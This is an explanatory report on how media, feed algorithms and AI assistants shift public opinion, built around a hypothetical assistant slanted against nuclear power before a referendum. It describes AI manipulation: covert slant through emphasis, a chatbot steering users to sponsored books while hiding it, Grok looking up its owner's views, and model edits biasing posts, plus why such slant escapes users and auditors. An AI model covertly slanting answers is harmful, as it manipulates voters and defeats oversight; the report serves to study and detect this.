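On 15 April 1989, a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Four days later *The Sun*, Britain's most popular tabloid, published the first of several front pages that falsely blamed the fans. People in Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, began a boycott that continues today. For *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (2022), Foos and Bischof surveyed newsagents by telephone. In the city of Liverpool, 86% said they didn't sell *The Sun*, compared with about a tenth in the neighbouring counties.

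*The Sun* was also the country's most widely read opponent of the European Union. Of a sample of its editorials about the EU between 1996 and 2016, 92% were negative. The boycott therefore removed a steady supply of anti-EU material from one region, for a reason that had nothing to do with Europe. Foos and Bischof measured the effect with survey data from 1985 to 2004:

effect = change in Merseyside − change in the rest of northern England

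This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that opinion in the two areas would have moved in parallel without the boycott, as it had before 1989. The share of people who said they read *The Sun* fell from 18% to 7% in Merseyside and did not change in the rest of the north. Support for leaving the EU fell by about 11 percentage points more in Merseyside than elsewhere in the north, with a plausible range of 5 to 18. In the 2016 referendum, Merseyside's Leave vote was 8 to 9 percentage points below the level predicted from the 1975 referendum and the trend in other northern areas.

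Several details suggest that the newspaper was responsible. The change was largest among unskilled and semi-skilled workers, who had been the most likely to read *The Sun*, and it was larger among people who grew up during the boycott. Most of the change came between 1989 and 1994, before Merseyside became a priority area for EU development money. Many readers switched to the *Daily Mirror*, which was friendlier to the EU but rarely wrote about it. Between 1996 and 2000, the *Mirror* published one editorial mentioning European integration, while *The Sun* published 62, so the loss of hostile coverage probably mattered more than any new friendly coverage.

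Still, lost readers alone can't easily explain a fall of 11 percentage points in support for leaving the EU. The share of people reading *The Sun* also fell by 11 percentage points, so nearly every lost reader would have had to stop wanting to leave. Many of them can't have wanted to leave in the first place, because only about a fifth of people in the north did. Former readers may have influenced their families and friends, or the survey may have missed some former readers. Chance may also have exaggerated the effect, since the survey interviewed only 908 people in Merseyside over about two decades. This is good evidence that years of one-sided coverage can move opinion on one issue, but the true effect was probably smaller than 11 percentage points.

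Paulo da Silva (2025) used the same boycott to study whether a newspaper changes votes by changing what readers want or by changing what they think the parties stand for. Trinity College Dublin's *Sun newspaper boycott made people in Liverpool more left wing, study shows* (2025) reports that the boycott did both, with a larger effect on perceptions of the parties. People in the boycott area came to see Labour as more moderate and supported it more. A slanted assistant could likewise win votes for one side by making the other side sound extreme, without changing anyone's values.

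### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla (2025) directly studied what viewers learn from a channel, which election results can't show. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find regular Fox viewers, and paid some of them to watch CNN, Fox's more liberal rival. As they explain to Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they first asked people which hours they would be willing to watch CNN, and only then chose at random whom to pay. The people they didn't pay had been just as willing, so willingness can't explain the difference between the groups.

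Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* describes an experiment with 763 participants. In September 2020, 304 of them could earn 15 dollars an hour by watching CNN, and they watched an average of 5.8 hours a week. To be paid, they had to pass quizzes about the programmes, on which they averaged 12.4 correct answers out of 15.

*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) describes how regular Fox viewers' beliefs changed when they were paid to watch CNN instead. These viewers seemed unlikely to be persuaded, because they were overwhelmingly conservative and had been watching about 14 hours of prime-time Fox a week. Compared with viewers who were not paid, they were 6 percentage points more likely to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police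 funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail.

Their broader loyalties changed little. They rated Donald Trump 3 points lower out of 100, but the experiment had no visible effect on which party they identified with or how they voted. Their attitudes to policing, race and climate change stayed much the same. Most of them went back to Fox when the payments stopped. Lempinen reports that the changes had faded two months later, although Yale Alumni Magazine calls the later data inconclusive.

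About 23 hours of CNN therefore lowered Trump's rating by 3 points, which makes the earlier estimate of 2 to 5 points for a single slanted answer look high. But opinions of a sitting president are unusually firm, these viewers distrusted CNN, and the researchers didn't measure the effect until three days after the payments ended. The change in opinions on voting by mail, which the pandemic had recently made a major issue, is probably a better guide to a vote on new power stations. Even that change may overstate the effect of one slanted source, because the viewers swapped a conservative channel for a liberal one. Swapping to a neutral channel would probably have changed their opinions less.

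Much of the change came from facts that one channel reported and the other left out. Fox said little about Trump's mistakes in the pandemic, while CNN said little about his success in getting Israel and some Arab states to establish normal relations. After a month of watching CNN, participants were also more likely to think that Fox would not report it if Trump did something bad. They noticed Fox's omissions even though they had not become more favourable to CNN. A voter who gets all her information about nuclear power from one AI assistant has no second source to compare it with.

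### X's algorithm and Meta's

The algorithm that decides which posts people see can slant a social media feed even if none of the posts are slanted. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the effect of X's algorithm in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). X let users choose between the "For you" feed, which an algorithm selects and orders, and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they follow. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, for about seven weeks.

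Of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, 580 had to switch to the algorithmic feed and 626 stayed where they were. Those who switched became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their overall views on policies and current events became 0.12 SD more conservative, equivalent to 3 points on a scale with an SD of 25, though the true effect could be between 1 and 5 points. Their party identification did not change.

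The algorithm behind this shift raised the conservative share of political posts only slightly, from 31.3% in the chronological feed to 34.2%. It also cut posts by news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% of the feed and showed more posts by political activists, so the extra conservative posts may explain only part of the effect.

The other 3,759 people had been using the algorithm before the experiment. About half of them switched to the chronological feed, and their political views did not change. This group was three times as large as the other, so a small sample does not explain the result.

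An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram also found no detectable effect on users' political attitudes. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta, which owns both platforms, gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. This changed the political content they saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms. Many people took the lack of effect on attitudes as evidence that feed algorithms have little influence on politics.

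The two results are compatible because Meta's experiment only switched the algorithm off, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect when they did that. Their explanation is that an algorithm introduces people to accounts they then choose to follow, and posts by those accounts still appear in the chronological feed after the algorithm is switched off. On X, people who switched to the algorithm were more likely to start following conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would already be following such accounts, so switching it off would change little.

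This explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the rest, and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these people may have differed in personality or other ways the survey did not measure. The platforms also differ. If Facebook's algorithm did not favour one side in 2020, there is no reason to expect that switching it on or off would have moved average opinion.

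Taking an assistant away from people who have used it for years may be a poor test of its influence. If they have already absorbed its view of nuclear power, they will answer a survey much like those who still use it. However, the mechanism on X may not apply to assistants, because their users don't follow accounts. Users' exposure to an assistant's slant ends when they stop asking it questions, unless it has led them to websites or newsletters with the same slant.

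### Why campaigns persuade so few people

Political campaigns try much harder to persuade people than a slightly slanted assistant would, and they mostly fail. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments on advertising and contact with voters, such as home visits. Their best estimate of the average effect on candidate choice in American general elections was zero.

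They found exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people long before election day, but the effect faded before the vote. Persuasion also worked better in party primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow a party label. The vote on nuclear power stations is a ballot measure, so the effect of persuasion there is probably above zero, at least if the parties don't take clear sides.

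Free newspapers also did not have the effects their slant would suggest. The experiment in Virginia gave some people *The Washington Post* and others the conservative *Washington Times*. Foos and Bischof note that neither subscription changed opinions on the Iraq War, which was much discussed at the time. According to Martin and Yurukoglu, both newspapers increased the Democratic vote, so the slant of *The Washington Times* can't explain its effect on readers.

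These findings conflict less with the Fox News results than they seem to. A gain of 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points is so small that a typical field experiment would miss it. Fox also had up to four years to produce that gain, while a campaign leaflet gets a minute of attention. The findings are harder to reconcile with the 6 percentage points estimated for Fox in 2008, or the 11 for *The Sun*.

Foos and Bischof suggest that larger effects are likely when coverage is one-sided, the issue is new enough that people don't have firm opinions, and the audience did not come looking for politics. They cite an experiment in which voters changed their minds after messages on birth control but not after messages on abortion, a far more prominent issue. General elections rarely meet these conditions, because both sides advertise and most voters have a party. By contrast, readers of *The Sun* in early-1990s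 Britain had heard much less about European integration and got a single view of it almost every week.

An assistant's slant on nuclear power would meet only some of these conditions. The assistant would be one-sided, but its users would also hear from both campaigns in the months before the referendum. A slant that began years earlier, before anyone had proposed a vote, would face less resistance.

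### How an assistant differs from a channel

Fox could raise a subject with its viewers every evening, but an assistant mostly has to wait for a question. This may limit its influence over which issues people consider important, a kind of influence that mattered in several of these cases. After a month of watching CNN, Fox viewers considered the pandemic more important than the negative consequences of racial protests, and X's algorithm changed which issues people prioritized. An assistant that discusses nuclear power only when asked can't easily make it the main issue of an election. However, people usually read an answer they asked for, whereas a television can be on with nobody watching.

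An assistant also has no known party affiliation. Fox's reputation attracted people who already agreed with it, which left fewer viewers to convert. In 2000, 37.5% of its viewers were Republicans, compared with 26.2% of everyone else. An assistant that people use for tax forms draws supporters and opponents of nuclear power more evenly. Its apparent neutrality may also make it more convincing. Martin and Yurukoglu cite research in which newspaper endorsements won votes when readers didn't expect them from that paper. But hiding a slant may add less influence than one would expect, since Fox kept its influence after its slant became obvious, and CNN changed the beliefs of people who distrusted it.

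A television channel broadcasts the same programme to all its viewers, so Martin and Yurukoglu could measure each channel's slant from transcripts, and a politician who objects to a report on Fox can reply the same evening. An assistant writes a separate answer for each user, so a campaign for nuclear power stations might never see the answers it needed to rebut. Viewers also talk about programmes they have all seen, which can spread the message or expose it to criticism, whereas two people who ask an assistant about nuclear waste may not know that their answers had the same slant.

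Many people use assistants without any interest in politics, much as readers bought the tabloid *The Sun* for football and celebrities and came across its views on Brussels along the way. Broockman and Kalla (2025) similarly argue in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption* that people get into the habit of watching a partisan channel for reasons other than politics, even if they don't fully share its slant. But unlike a *Sun* reader, who had to turn past the editorial to reach the sports pages, a student who asks an assistant for help with algebra sees nothing about reactors. Years of good help with algebra may instead make her more inclined to believe the assistant when she asks what a reactor costs.

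## Whether small effects fade, add up or spread

A voter who reads one slanted answer about nuclear power in spring may have forgotten most of it by an autumn referendum. But she may ask again every month, or repeat what she read to people who never use the assistant. Researchers have measured how fast such effects fade, but they have hardly studied how repeated effects add up, and most of what they know about spread comes from mathematical models.

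### What is left after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some of their British participants again one month after a conversation with GPT-4o. 36% of the immediate effect remained for the first chat and 42% for the second.

Lin and colleagues report a similar share, 34%, for candidate preference in the American experiment after more than a month. Vargiu and Nai see this as an answer to critics who think such shifts are too short-lived to matter. But the figure is less solid than it looks, because it comes from comparing individuals. On average, people kept about a third of whatever change they showed right after the conversation, and some of them may have changed for reasons unrelated to the candidate the model argued for. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups gives 26%, and the difference still left between the groups could be due to chance alone. Lin and colleagues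 reply that a direct comparison easily misses an effect that has shrunk this much, and their simulations support this. If the 16% of participants who did not return had all gone back to their original opinions, the 34% would fall to 25%.

At the follow-up, people who had talked to the pro-Harris model were still 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her than people who had talked to the pro-Trump model, which was nearly all of the original gap. The gap in stated votes for Trump had disappeared.

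The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In it, 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again in September 2026, half of them ten months or more after their conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of the original. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on donations to charity, the AI's effect was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

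Some effects fade faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a five-minute chat about how Republicans think made Democrats feel warmer towards them, but about 21% of the effect was left a week later. Others hardly fade. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found no decay after two weeks among 400 people, and *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found the same in a study of about 50. The effect on intellectual humility may last partly because nobody campaigns against it, whereas a voter who has read a slanted answer about reactors will soon hear from the other side.

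Political advertising is a closer comparison. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) studied advertisements in the American elections of 2000 and 2006. Most of their effect faded quickly, but part of it lasted at least six weeks in the presidential campaign.

If 25% to 42% of an effect remains after a month, an answer that moved a reader by 2 to 5 points would leave a shift of about 0.5 to 2 points.

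### Forgetting or politeness

In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock discusses two reasons an effect might fade. People may forget what they read, or they may no longer feel any need to please the researchers.

If the effect fades because people forget, it was real at first, and another answer from a slanted assistant can restore it. If participants were just being polite, part of the 2 to 5 points was never a change in belief. Politeness can't explain everything, because some of the AI's effect remained up to ten months later, when few participants could have remembered what they were expected to say.

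### Two models that fit the same data

Suppose a voter reads one slanted answer a month, each answer moves her by *d* points, and 40% of its effect is left after a month. The effect could fade this much in at least two ways.

In a fading model, each month keeps 40% of whatever was left. After two months 16% of the first answer's effect remains, and after three months 6%. The total just after the latest answer approaches

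$$d + 0.4d + 0.4^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-0.4} \approx 1.67d$$

Each new answer then only replaces what has faded since the last one.

In a lasting-share model, 40% of each effect becomes permanent and the other 60% disappears within the month. After *n* monthly answers the total is

$$d + 0.4(n-1)d$$

which is 5.4*d* after twelve answers and keeps rising. It can't rise forever, because someone who already gives nuclear power a score of 0 has no further to move.

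| Monthly answers so far | Total in the fading model | Total in the lasting-share model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.0*d* | 1.0*d* |
| 2 | 1.4*d* | 1.4*d* |
| 3 | 1.6*d* | 1.8*d* |
| 6 | 1.7*d* | 3.0*d* |
| 12 | 1.7*d* | 5.4*d* |
| 24 | 1.7*d* | 10.2*d* |

If each answer moves her by 2 points, a year of monthly answers adds up to 3.3 points in the fading model and 10.8 in the lasting-share model. A follow-up after one month can't show which model is right, because both predict exactly the same shift until the third answer.

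Few people ask about nuclear power every month. For someone who asks every three months, the fading model gives a total of 1.07*d*, so the answers barely add up. The lasting-share model gives 2.2*d* after four answers.

The ten-month follow-up fits neither model. The fading model predicts that about 1% of an effect is left after five months and almost nothing after ten, while the lasting-share model predicts 40%. The measured share at ten months was 14%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 26%. The comparison is rough, because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments with different AI models. But both figures fit a mixture in which 14% of each effect is permanent and the other 86% shrinks to 30% of its size every month. Twelve monthly answers would then add up to 2.9*d*, or 5.8 points if *d* is 2. If the 14% is also fading slowly, the total would eventually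 level off.

### Whether the twelfth answer works as well as the first

All these calculations assume that every answer moves people as far as the first one did. The best evidence against this is *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion, But Only In the Short Term*, a study of 2,588 people. Those who received three persuasive messages about climate change, two days or a week apart, moved no further than those who received one.

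Repetition made the effect last longer. With three messages, 83% of it remained a week later, compared with 32% with one. By eight weeks the advantage had gone, and only 6 to 8% of people were still persuaded. In this study, repetition kept the effect close to its original size for a while but did not make it larger.

In the experiment with spoken answers about Australian politicians, the fifth and sixth answers also added almost nothing to the first four. An assistant that gives the same three objections to nuclear power every month would probably follow this pattern. One that brings up a new objection each time might do more, because the voter would learn something new.

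Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that academics and pundits have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media both decay and accumulate. In the paper's experiments, the effect of one short article or video clip could last up to a week.

### The measurement that would settle it

Researchers could distinguish between the models by giving one group slanted answers about the same issue every month for a year and another group fair ones. They would have to measure people's opinions just before each new answer, when most of the previous answer's temporary effect has gone. If each slanted answer moves people by 2 points, the gap between the groups just before the twelfth answer would be 1.3 points under the fading model and 8.8 points under the lasting-share model.

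With a standard deviation of 25 points, a study with fewer than 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large. It would be difficult to keep them in the study for a year and to persuade an ethics board to allow twelve months of undisclosed bias. Another survey six months after the last answer would show whether the lasting share of the effect persists.

A cheaper test would follow people for three months after a single conversation. The fading model predicts that 40% of the effect will remain after one month, 16% after two and 6% after three, while the lasting-share model predicts 40% each time. This test needs many more people, about 3,500 in each group for an initial effect of 5 points, and it can't show whether later answers shift beliefs as much as the first.

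### What long-term studies of AI use have measured

Nobody seems to have run a year-long experiment on whether small effects on beliefs fade, add up or spread. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that followed chatbot users for three to twelve weeks. These measured loneliness, intimacy, dependence on the AI and how human it seemed, but not political opinions. Mitchell and colleagues warn that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect than manipulation in a single session.

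In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI every day for five days. Repeated use affected how close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. If regular use makes an assistant seem more competent, a slanted answer could influence a long-standing user more than a study participant who is new to the chatbot, though the study did not test this.

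Other studies from 2026 include later measurements but few repeated conversations. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) surveyed people again at least a month after one political conversation with a chatbot. In *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), 287 people returned about two months after talking with an animated AI character about the environment, and then had a second session. The later results reflect both sessions, so they don't isolate the effect of the first.

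*Talk2AI* (2026) is the dataset that comes closest to what the models require. It contains more than 30,000 turns of persuasive conversation, collected in several waves, with a measure of persuasion after every session. It could show whether people change their views less in later conversations than in earlier ones.

### How opinions spread by averaging

Most voters will never ask the assistant about nuclear power, but many will talk to someone who has. Averaging models from mathematical sociology describe how an opinion might spread from one person to another.

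In the simplest version, the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to. For example, suppose two neighbours score 60 and 40 on support for nuclear power, and each gives a weight of 0.75 to their own opinion and 0.25 to the other's. After one conversation their scores are 55 and 45, after two they are 52.5 and 47.5, and eventually they converge on 50.

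Adding an assistant that always takes a position of 20 eventually pulls both neighbours all the way down to 20 if each gives it even a little weight, because it is the only participant that never changes position. Real people also base their opinions on other things, such as their electricity bills, their values or a nearby power station. The Friedkin–Johnsen model allows for this by giving every person's original opinion a permanent weight.

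Let *a* be the weight that people give to the assistant and *b* the weight they give to their own evidence, with the rest going to other people. *A* is the assistant's position, *E* is the average position that people's own evidence supports, and *x* is average opinion. If everyone is equally influential, each round of conversation changes the average to

$$x_{\text{new}} = aA + bE + (1-a-b)\,x$$

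Opinion stops moving when the new average equals the old one. Setting them equal and solving for *x* gives

$$x - E = \frac{a}{a+b}\,(A - E)$$

The long-run shift is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the gap between the assistant's position and the position the public would otherwise hold.

With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.18, this share is 0.02/0.20, or 10%. If average support would be 50 without the assistant, and the assistant's position is 20, average support ends up at 47. The assistant directly lowers support by only 0.6 points in the first round. The other 2.4 points build up as people repeat their slightly changed opinions to each other, until their own evidence keeps support from falling further.

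The 0.02 is an average across voters, so it could mean that a tenth of them give the assistant a weight of 0.2 and the rest never consult it. If everyone hears from a fair cross-section of the public, support falls by 7.9 points among users and by 2.5 points among non-users. Non-users still account for about three-quarters of the national shift, because there are nine times as many of them.

The result depends heavily on *b*:

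| Weight on own evidence (*b*) | Share of the gap closed in the long run | Shift if the gap is 30 points | Rounds to get halfway |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.18 | 10% | 3 | about 3 |
| 0.08 | 20% | 6 | about 7 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 15 | about 17 |
| 0.002 | 91% | 27 | about 31 |
| 0 | 100% | 30 | about 34 |

As *b* approaches zero, the public moves all the way to the assistant's position, even though people give the assistant a weight of only 2%. This is most plausible for questions on which few people have firsthand experience, such as the safety of a waste store that does not exist yet. Independent newspapers also hold opinion in place, so they count towards *b* in this model unless their journalists get their facts from the same assistant.

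The weights are invented for illustration, and nobody seems to have measured them for an assistant in a survey or experiment. The model also doesn't specify how long a round lasts. If people discuss nuclear power twice a year, 17 rounds take more than eight years. A 30-point gap between the assistant and the public is also large for a slight slant. With the original weights and an assistant only 10 points below the public, the long-run shift is 1 point.

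In the averaging model, if the company replaced the slanted assistant with a fair one, each round would remove a fifth of the remaining shift when *a* + *b* is 0.2. If the assistant instead stopped answering and people had no evidence of their own, the shift would not fade.

### When an AI edits what people tell each other

People also communicate through an assistant when it polishes one person's post or explains it to another. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) combines measurements of this editing with a theorem and simulations.

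Researchers gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 disputed topics, including nuclear energy, and asked them to write social media posts that kept the original meaning. Classifiers then scored how strongly each text favoured one side. When asked to improve existing posts, Gemma 3, one of the nine, made them more favourable to every topic except atheism. Most of the other models had similar biases. On atheism, the models expressed a positive view when asked directly but made other people's posts more negative, so a test that only asks an AI for its opinion could miss bias in its edits.

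For a network where everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, the theorem gives the effect of such edits by the same averaging formula, with *b* as the weight people give to their original opinion. If *b* is 0.18 and the AI moves each post 2.4% of the way towards its own position, *a* is 0.02. With a gap of 30 points, editing shifts the average post by 0.7 points, and the network amplifies this to a 3-point shift in opinion.

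Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with editing patterns estimated from Gemma's output. They invented the users' original opinions and stubbornness. When 60% of the simulated users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias that the AI would have introduced by editing everyone's original opinion once. This was the largest ratio across the settings they tried. They did not measure whether edited posts changed real people's minds.

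They also tested the "Explain this post" feature on X, using its published instructions and 78 real posts about abortion. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. Most of this bias came from one instruction, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the bias was no longer statistically clear. A platform could therefore bias millions of explanations with one instruction that doesn't mention abortion.

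### Models that learn from beliefs they helped to form

The public's opinions also end up in the text that the next AI model learns from. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this loop in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, using theorems but no data. In their model, people start with imperfect but unbiased information and then average their beliefs with other people's. An AI learns from these beliefs, combines them into one answer and feeds it back to everyone. The ideal result is the simple average of what people knew at the start.

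The AI in this model has no slant of its own, but it can still lead the public astray. People talk mostly within their own group, so the majority's early errors get repeated until they seem better supported than they are. An AI that retrains quickly learns these beliefs, passes them back to the public, and then trains on the result. The main theorem concerns how much weight the AI's training should give to each group. If the AI retrains faster than a certain speed, essentially no single set of weights improves on having no AI in all the societies considered. Some sets of weights do if it retrains more slowly.

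Giving the majority too much weight makes learning worse at any level of segregation. If the majority is two-thirds of the population, this happens once its beliefs get more than 80% of the weight in training. When people rely only a little on the AI, giving the minority extra weight improves learning at moderate levels of segregation but worsens it when the groups are well mixed or almost completely separate.

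In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, several specialised AIs, each of which learns about one topic from the people who know it best, improve learning on every topic. Replacing them with one general AI makes learning worse on at least one topic. People in the model receive no new evidence after the start, but real voters can read about a reactor that opened late or ran safely for a decade, and this should correct some of the errors.

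Adding the training loop to the earlier averaging formula gives a rough idea of how much the loop could amplify a deliberate slant. Suppose the assistant, instead of staying at 20, learns from the public and always ends up 30 points below it. With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.18, the long-run shift grows only from 3 points to 3.3. With *b* = 0.02, it doubles from 15 points to 30. If people had no evidence of their own, support would fall by 0.6 points every round until it reached the bottom of the scale.

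Real training is less direct than this, because companies choose and filter their data, and much of it is older than any chatbot. But text written with a slanted assistant's help could remain on the web after the company removes the slant, and later models, including competitors' models, could learn from it.

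## Whether anyone would notice

Users, outside researchers, pollsters and the company's own staff could each discover that an assistant is biased. How soon they do depends on how clear the evidence is, and in the best-known real case it was unusually clear.

### How people found out about Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 late on 9 July 2025. Within two days, several users had noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes paying $22.50 for a month's subscription and reproducing the behaviour on the first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. Grok shows users an outline of its reasoning, and the outline listed a search for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas and Gaza. When the data scientist Jeremy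 Howard asked about the same conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk, according to *Grok searches for Elon Musk’s opinion before answering tough questions*.

The Decoder (2025) reports that by 13 July xAI had added a note to Grok's system prompt saying that this behavior was not "the desired policy" and that a fix to the model was coming. Two days later, the company explained that Grok, having no opinion of its own, had searched for what xAI or Musk thought so that it could match their views. xAI added an instruction for Grok to rely on its own analysis instead.

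Molloy (2026), in *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, still treats Musk as the one AI owner caught pushing politics into a chatbot's answers. Grok's searches alone don't prove that anyone intended this. Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt, which asked for sources from all sides, and thought the behaviour was probably an accident. When asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom it supported, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

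People found the problem quickly because many were already suspicious of Grok's owner and because the searches were visible on the screen. An assistant that leans against nuclear power through emphasis and wording would leave no such visible evidence, because a screenshot would show an ordinary-looking answer that mentions cost overruns first.

### What users notice

The experiment with secretly sponsored e-books gives the best figures on what users notice unaided. Salvi and colleagues asked participants afterwards whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Only 22.3% said yes when the chatbot had tried to persuade them to pick sponsored books, and 14.6% when it had also tried to hide the persuasion.

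The people who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot had favoured. Of the books they identified, 80.1% were sponsored in the first group and 68.0% in the second. In two other groups, where sponsored books were only listed first, the figures were 37.6% with a chatbot and 24.4% with a search engine. Guessing would give about 20%. The published averages imply that roughly one person in ten in these last two groups also reported steering. Some people evidently suspect bias whatever they see, so the subtle persuasion may have raised the share of suspicious users by only about 5 percentage points.

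Participants' average score for identifying promoted books was only 35.1% even with a warning and "Sponsored" labels. The warning and labels also barely changed what people chose. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some participants did not think of a labelled promotion as bias.

Political slant should be harder to spot than a promoted book, though people can spot it when an omission is obvious. In research described by Stanford GSB, users rated an answer about the death penalty as left-leaning when it left out victims' families and deterrence. But they were judging the answer for bias, which few people do when they want to know what a reactor costs. Missing answers are even harder to notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) points out that users may not realise a model is withholding anything when it avoids a subject without openly refusing.

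Even if only 15% of 100,000 voters who read the slanted answers about nuclear power became suspicious, 15,000 people might complain. But people also complain about fair answers. If 10% of readers suspect bias in fair answers on other subjects, nuclear power attracts only 50% more complaints than an average topic. The company could see the difference by counting complaints by topic, but a journalist reading a sample of them probably couldn't.

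### How auditors put a number on slant

Outside researchers can look for slant more systematically. *LLM Audit Miami*, a researcher's slides, lists several ways to measure it. Some auditors give the assistant opinion surveys. Others collect its ordinary answers and have people or another AI model rate them for slant.

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested the models behind six chatbots by asking them direct questions. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro did so in 70%, according to The Decoder. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the newspaper limited each answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second point of view. The limit can't be the whole explanation, since more than 90% of Gemini's answers included arguments from both sides. But ChatGPT normally answers a question about taxes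 in several paragraphs, which may be more balanced than a 30-word answer.

Human raters disagree with one another. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), two research assistants graded the same conversations for behaviours such as flattery and pushing back against false ideas. Their grades for individual behaviours correlated at 0.41 and their overall grades at 0.52, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Political slant is probably no easier to agree on.

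AI judges are cheap and fairly consistent, but they may share the slant they are meant to detect. If the judge also gives the most weight to cost overruns when assessing nuclear power, it will rate the slanted answer as fair.

Whoever does the rating, the same question gets a somewhat different answer each time, so auditors need enough answers to tell slant from chance. To compare two sets of answers, such as those from two assistants, the number needed in each set is

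$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the difference between the two average ratings, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a difference of 0.1 SD, each set needs about 1,570 answers. An auditor needs the same number for each additional topic, and should vary the questions, because answers to one question are weak evidence about the rest of the topic.

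Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many answers. So an audit that finds nothing may have been too small. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) makes this point about tests for social bias in a model's internal workings, and recommends reporting such a result as "underpowered" instead of "unbiased".

### The Princeton audit of real accounts

An assistant may also give different people different answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton tested this in users' own ChatGPT accounts from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterm elections. The 160 participants lived in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. They described their politics to the researchers, who did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

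Participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their ChatGPT accounts. Some questions were about candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news, and others asked for voting advice. The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on, so that it could draw on the person's earlier conversations, and twice with it off. Participants could read all the answers and hide private details before sharing them.

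Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They saw the four answers to a question together, in random order, without knowing which had used memory. Since two answers differ even when nothing has changed, the researchers subtracted this ordinary variation:

effect of memory = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between two answers without memory

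The result was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party. The slant changed most for questions about news.

The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright endorsement in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, but the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone. They think the slant came from what the answers emphasised.

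A few answers changed much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer with memory off scored 0, and the one with memory on scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

The results are preliminary, and they may understate personalisation because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with its memory off. The design also can't detect a slant that is the same for everyone. If an assistant were biased against nuclear power in every account, comparing its answers with memory on and off would show no difference. The researchers would need to compare the answers with another assistant's, or with a text that experts consider fair, to find that slant.

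### How large a slant matters

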